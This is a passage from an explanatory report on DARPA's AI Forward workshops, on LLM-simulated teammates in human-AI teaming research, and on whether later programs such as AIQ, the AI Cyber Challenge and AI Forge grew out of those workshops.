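All five models were too positive. They also rarely produced language that challenged authority, and all but GPT-4o-mini used far more subjective language than the real team. GPT-4o-mini did best at correcting its excess positivity once it was given the logs. The smallest Llama 3.1 model sometimes got the task wrong and attempted to write the whole simulation in a single reply.

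The test was easier than it looks because the human baseline came from a single mission, and the researchers had included that mission's logs in the fuller prompts. Even so, the models drifted away from the conversation in those prompts. But one successful team is a narrow standard for how people talk, and some of the drift might have fallen within the normal range for human teams. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

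Almutairi and colleagues built VirT-Lab, a system in which simulated people not only talk but also remember, act and move around a two-dimensional map. The researchers recreated an ASIST mission in which a medic, an engineer and a transporter have to find and rescue 35 victims. They ran it 20 times, half with teammates who trusted each other highly and half with teammates who did not, and then gave the simulated people a survey adapted from the one the human players had answered.

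The simulated teams rated themselves lower than the human teams on all six dimensions of teamwork. The gaps were widest for coordination and the emergence of leaders, and narrowest for trust. Some of the difference could come from the survey, because the researchers had modified it and because language models may not use rating scales as people do, as Nguyen and colleagues had warned.

A more worrying result for teamwork research is that VirT-Lab's simulated teams still rescued all 35 victims when the researchers prevented them from communicating. They took an average of 718 steps, compared with 731 when they could talk. The researchers ran each version only three times, so the difference means little. They suggest that the search was too simple to require much discussion. But if a team can do a task equally well without talking, the task is a poor test of whether an AI communicates well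 with its teammates.

An earlier paper on the same system, *VirtLab* (2025), found more fear and anxiety in the simulated teams than in the human ones, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found too much cheerfulness. Since these errors are opposite, researchers can't fix them with one standard correction for emotional tone. They would have to check each new combination of model, prompt and task against human teams, which uses up some of the time simulation was supposed to save.

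Some gaps may persist even as the models improve. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a digital twin can copy the patterns in people's behavior but not the emotions, bodies and senses that produce them. They expect simulations to be least reliable for questions such as how people react to a robot's physical form or to an AI that seems to have acted without integrity. They also found it hard to simulate hostile or disruptive people, partly because companies train their models to avoid such behavior. This is a serious limitation for military work, where an AI may have to cope with a frightened or contemptuous teammate.

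A simulation without feelings can still be useful if it predicts what people will do, but it is hard to know when it does. Nguyen and colleagues planned a validation study that would vary a twin's openness, agreeableness and tendency to trust AI, along with the AI's competence and transparency. They predicted, for example, that twins with a high tendency to trust would trust the AI more at the start. But a language model instructed to be trusting may simply follow the instruction, and its training data may also include the psychology papers behind the prediction. Only a comparison with real people in the same conditions would rule out these explanations.

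### The case for using them anyway

Simulation gives researchers control they can't have over volunteers. They can change one trait while holding everything else fixed, repeat a mission as often as they like, and study conflicts that would be unethical to provoke among real people. For some purposes, the simulated people don't have to be especially lifelike. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which has no evident connection to EMHAT, tested AI agents in a cooperative cooking game with partners played by GPT-5-mini. All the partners had the same game manual, but their prompts made some cooperative, some assertive and some cautious. The researchers wanted partners who behaved differently enough from one another to show whether an agent could adjust.

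Used this way, simulation is better for finding faults than for certifying that an AI is ready. If an AI teammate ignores a simulated medic who has gone silent, its developers have found a likely fault without recruiting anyone, and can confirm it with a few human sessions. If it handles every simulated medic well, they have learned less, because real medics may do things the simulation leaves out. In the experiment with 32 conditions, researchers could run all 640 sessions in simulation, then recruit people for the conditions where the AI did worst and for a random sample of the rest.

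## Which later DARPA programs grew from AI Forward?

DARPA seems to have publicly tied only FoundSci, FACT and EMHAT to AI Forward. Two full programs, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) and AI Forge, have similar aims, but DARPA does not mention the workshops when describing either program.

The strongest evidence that a program grew from AI Forward is a statement by DARPA that it did. Shared people or specific ideas are weaker evidence, and a shared subject or close timing is the weakest.

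| Effort | Announced | Does DARPA state a link? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundSci, FACT, EMHAT | 2023–24 | Yes | FoundSci and FACT match ideas from the workshops |
| AI Forge | 2026 | No, it credits a White House plan | Same office, and its manager also ran FACT |
| AIQ | 2024 | No | Same office, and it fits the theory thrust |
| AI Cyber Challenge | 2023 | No, it gives another origin | Same office, and it began just after the workshops |

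Even the stated link is imprecise, because Fisher did not say which white papers led to which project. A connection to a full program may also appear in DARPA's budget documents but not on its program pages.

### Why the trail is hard to follow

Fisher called the papers "raw material for new programs" in her DARPA interview, but said that such programs come from managers' conversations with researchers about what is possible and where the money would do the most good. A manager who took an idea from AI Forward would therefore have mixed it with many others and might not remember its source.

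DARPA was also making it easier to start programs. At an I2O event in late 2023, an official said the agency wanted "messier, earlier, half-baked new starts," according to DARPA's Q&A record. New managers had often spent a year on a preliminary study, called a seedling, before proposing a program. Now an idea from the workshops could go straight into a full program, without a smaller project to show the connection.

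Similar subject matter is poor evidence that a later program grew out of AI Forward, because the workshops covered so many topics. Suppose any program that grew out of them would resemble one of their 35 final ideas, and an unrelated program on trustworthy AI would have a 90 percent chance of resembling one too. Finding a resemblance would then multiply the odds of a connection by only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1.

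The AI Cyber Challenge did not grow out of AI Forward, although its timing and subject could suggest that it did. DARPA launched the competition at a security conference in August 2023, soon after the Boston workshop ended. It offered millions of dollars in prizes for AI systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software, and AI-enabled attacks had been a popular theme at the workshops.

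But at the late-2023 event, a DARPA official traced the competition to a finding that ChatGPT was roughly as good as specialized tools at finding and fixing bugs, and did substantially better when people gave it the further information it requested. The official said the competition was also, in some ways, a response to testimony by Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, and to the question of how to fix bugs very quickly and at scale. Turek told CSIS that program manager Perri Adams had designed the competition and used her connections to start talks with AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to give competitors access to their models, which DARPA could hardly have arranged in the days after the workshop.

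### AIQ: predicting what a model can do

DARPA announced AIQ in May 2024. The program tests the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modeling, can guarantee what an AI system will and will not be able to do.

In DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), program manager Patrick Shafto objected to evaluating AI with the kind of quiz given to people. A chatbot that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it, so its score may be a poor guide to how well it would answer questions outside the quiz.

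Scores can also misrepresent progress. The solicitation, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), cited research that traced seemingly sudden new abilities in larger models to poor scoring methods. For example, if a ten-step problem earns credit only when every step is right, a moderate improvement in skill can produce a large jump in scores. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will solve about 11 percent of such problems, while one that does so 95 percent of the time will solve about 60 percent.

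DARPA asked for guarantees at three levels:

- **Specific problems.** Use a model's results on some questions to predict its results on others that the researchers have held back. The prediction should come within 5 percent of the true value, so if the model scores 80, the prediction should fall between 76 and 84.
- **Classes of problems.** Predict how well a model will handle a whole type of task, such as logical reasoning, and later how it will handle combinations of types.
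- **Architectures.** Start from a class of problems and work out which model design will suit it best, ideally before anyone trains the model.

One of the mathematical tools DARPA suggested is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here x and y are two inputs, d(x, y) is the distance between them, and L is a fixed number. Suppose f is the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. If that probability is 0.9 for the original question, a rewording lies at a distance of 0.1, and L is 2, then the probability for the rewording can't fall below 0.7. Researchers can therefore know, without testing the new wording, that the model will still favor the right answer. But if L is 20, the formula allows a change of 2, and since a probability can't change by more than 1, the guarantee is worthless. AIQ's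 mathematicians therefore have to find limits tight enough to be useful.

The program has two technical areas. In one, teams led by people such as mathematicians, computer scientists and statisticians derive the guarantees. In the other, specialists in AI evaluation test those guarantees at scale on Llama and at least one other open model, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. DARPA does not let any organization work in both areas, which keeps the theorists from evaluating their own results.

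DARPA planned two phases of 18 months each and told applicants to budget for a start in January 2025. On that schedule, the first phase would have ended with an evaluation in July 2026. DARPA's program page, *AIQ*, lists no results, although individual teams may have published their own.

AIQ closely fits AI Forward's foundational theory thrust, since both are meant to establish the limits of an AI system. *Creating the AIQ Test* begins with the example of bridges, jets and rockets, which engineers can build reliably because they have the mathematics. Turek had made a similar argument in 2023. Shafto was already one of I2O's AI program managers late that year, so he would have had access to the white papers.

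However, DARPA chose the theory thrust before the workshops, and theory barely featured among the ideas Fisher reported from them. Her list did include better evaluation, but that was a common concern. Turek told CSIS in March 2024 that it was one of the most important problems in the field and that he hoped to see investment in it. Most likely, AIQ and AI Forward both grew out of what I2O's leaders already wanted, and the workshops added little to AIQ.

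### AI Forge and the White House plan

DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026. The program will pay university teams to make AI more understandable, reliable and secure in national security work. According to the launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the two agencies work closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

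The program has a direct personal connection to AI Forward's results, since its manager, Matthew Marge, also ran FACT.

AI Forge also belongs to the office that ran AI Forward, I2O, which is now called the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). The office's direction has not obviously changed. It had four research areas in late 2024, and three of them appear under the same names in Marge's (2026) slides, *Frontier AI for National Security*. The fourth has changed from "proficient" to "transformative" AI. DARPA still has six technical offices, but a Multi-X Office now covers microsystems, which had their own office in 2023.

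IPTO's name goes back to the 1960s, when the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider directed an office called that. I2O's leaders quoted Licklider in their 2024 DARPA slides, including his hope that "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly." The idea of human-AI teaming was thus about six decades old when AI Forward took it up.

Despite these connections, DARPA traces AI Forge to America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The program's research agenda, *AI Forge*, quotes the plan's recommendation that DARPA lead a program with CAISI and NSF in three research areas, which AI Forge now covers. DARPA says it also drew on a January 2026 workshop and conversations with the plan's authors. The agenda does not mention AI Forward.

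This does not fit Turek's account, in which DARPA's ideas come from the bottom up. Someone at DARPA may have suggested the recommendation to the White House, in which case experience with FACT or the workshops could have influenced it. But there seems to be no public evidence of this.

Some of the ideas from 2023 recur in the agenda. One of its 15 research challenges is how to build models that recognize the limits of their competence and ask for guidance when the stakes are high, which combines metacognition and friction. Another is how to evaluate AI systems that make scientific discoveries, a problem FoundSci would have faced if it had succeeded. The agenda also warns that automated explanations may be fluent but false and lead to "over-trust," the problem FACT set out to solve. By 2026, however, many researchers outside DARPA shared these concerns.

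DARPA's case for the program, as given in Marge's slides, is that the market will not produce the verifiable trust that national security requires. Turek was already making much the same argument in the spring of 2023, before the workshops began, so it can't have come from them.

### From sticky notes to pitch days

I2O considered using AI Forward's format again. According to DARPA, one of Fisher's colleagues said at the late-2023 event that the two had discussed similar events and were looking for ways to involve a broader range of the people the agency funds. It is unclear whether the office held another such workshop.

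The AI Forge workshop in January 2026 brought together eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. DARPA does not list university researchers among the participants. The workshop was meant to produce a consensus on which problems mattered most, whereas AI Forward had invited individuals to apply and asked them for as many ideas as possible.

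University researchers join AI Forge after companies and agencies have helped choose the problems, and they propose solutions. In 2023, researchers had helped propose the problems too. The new arrangement leaves less room for an idea nobody in government or industry has thought of, although DARPA plans to revise the list of problems every six months.

In return, researchers get a much clearer route to funding. AI Forward's participants handed over their papers and had to hope that a program manager would use them. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website of the company that runs the program's online platform, sets out the steps:

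1. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one of the challenges.
2. A governing council invites some of the teams to present their proposals at a Pitch Day.
3. The selected teams receive funding for 12 months.
4. The teams demonstrate their results to the council.

In a June letter to researchers, published in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge said project funding would range from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round capped it at $1.5 million, still 50% more than an AIE award, for projects two-thirds as long. Under the program's plans, AI companies would also supply computing power and credits for using their models, so university teams could study systems they would struggle to afford.

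DARPA's reason for the program is that industry neglects these problems, so the companies' role in it creates a tension. Companies probably know better than anyone which problems they have neglected, but they may also prefer research that helps their products or avoid subjects that would expose their weaknesses. DARPA openly seeks their participation. Its program page, *AI Forge*, offers companies a way to build their credibility in national security and help shape how future AI systems are verified.

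DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its initial request for information, and GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions in late 2026. Researchers from several of these institutions, including Northeastern, Colorado State and the University of Maryland, worked on FACT. The first round of applications has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners. GovSignals listed no active projects or published results and had not yet given a schedule for the second round.
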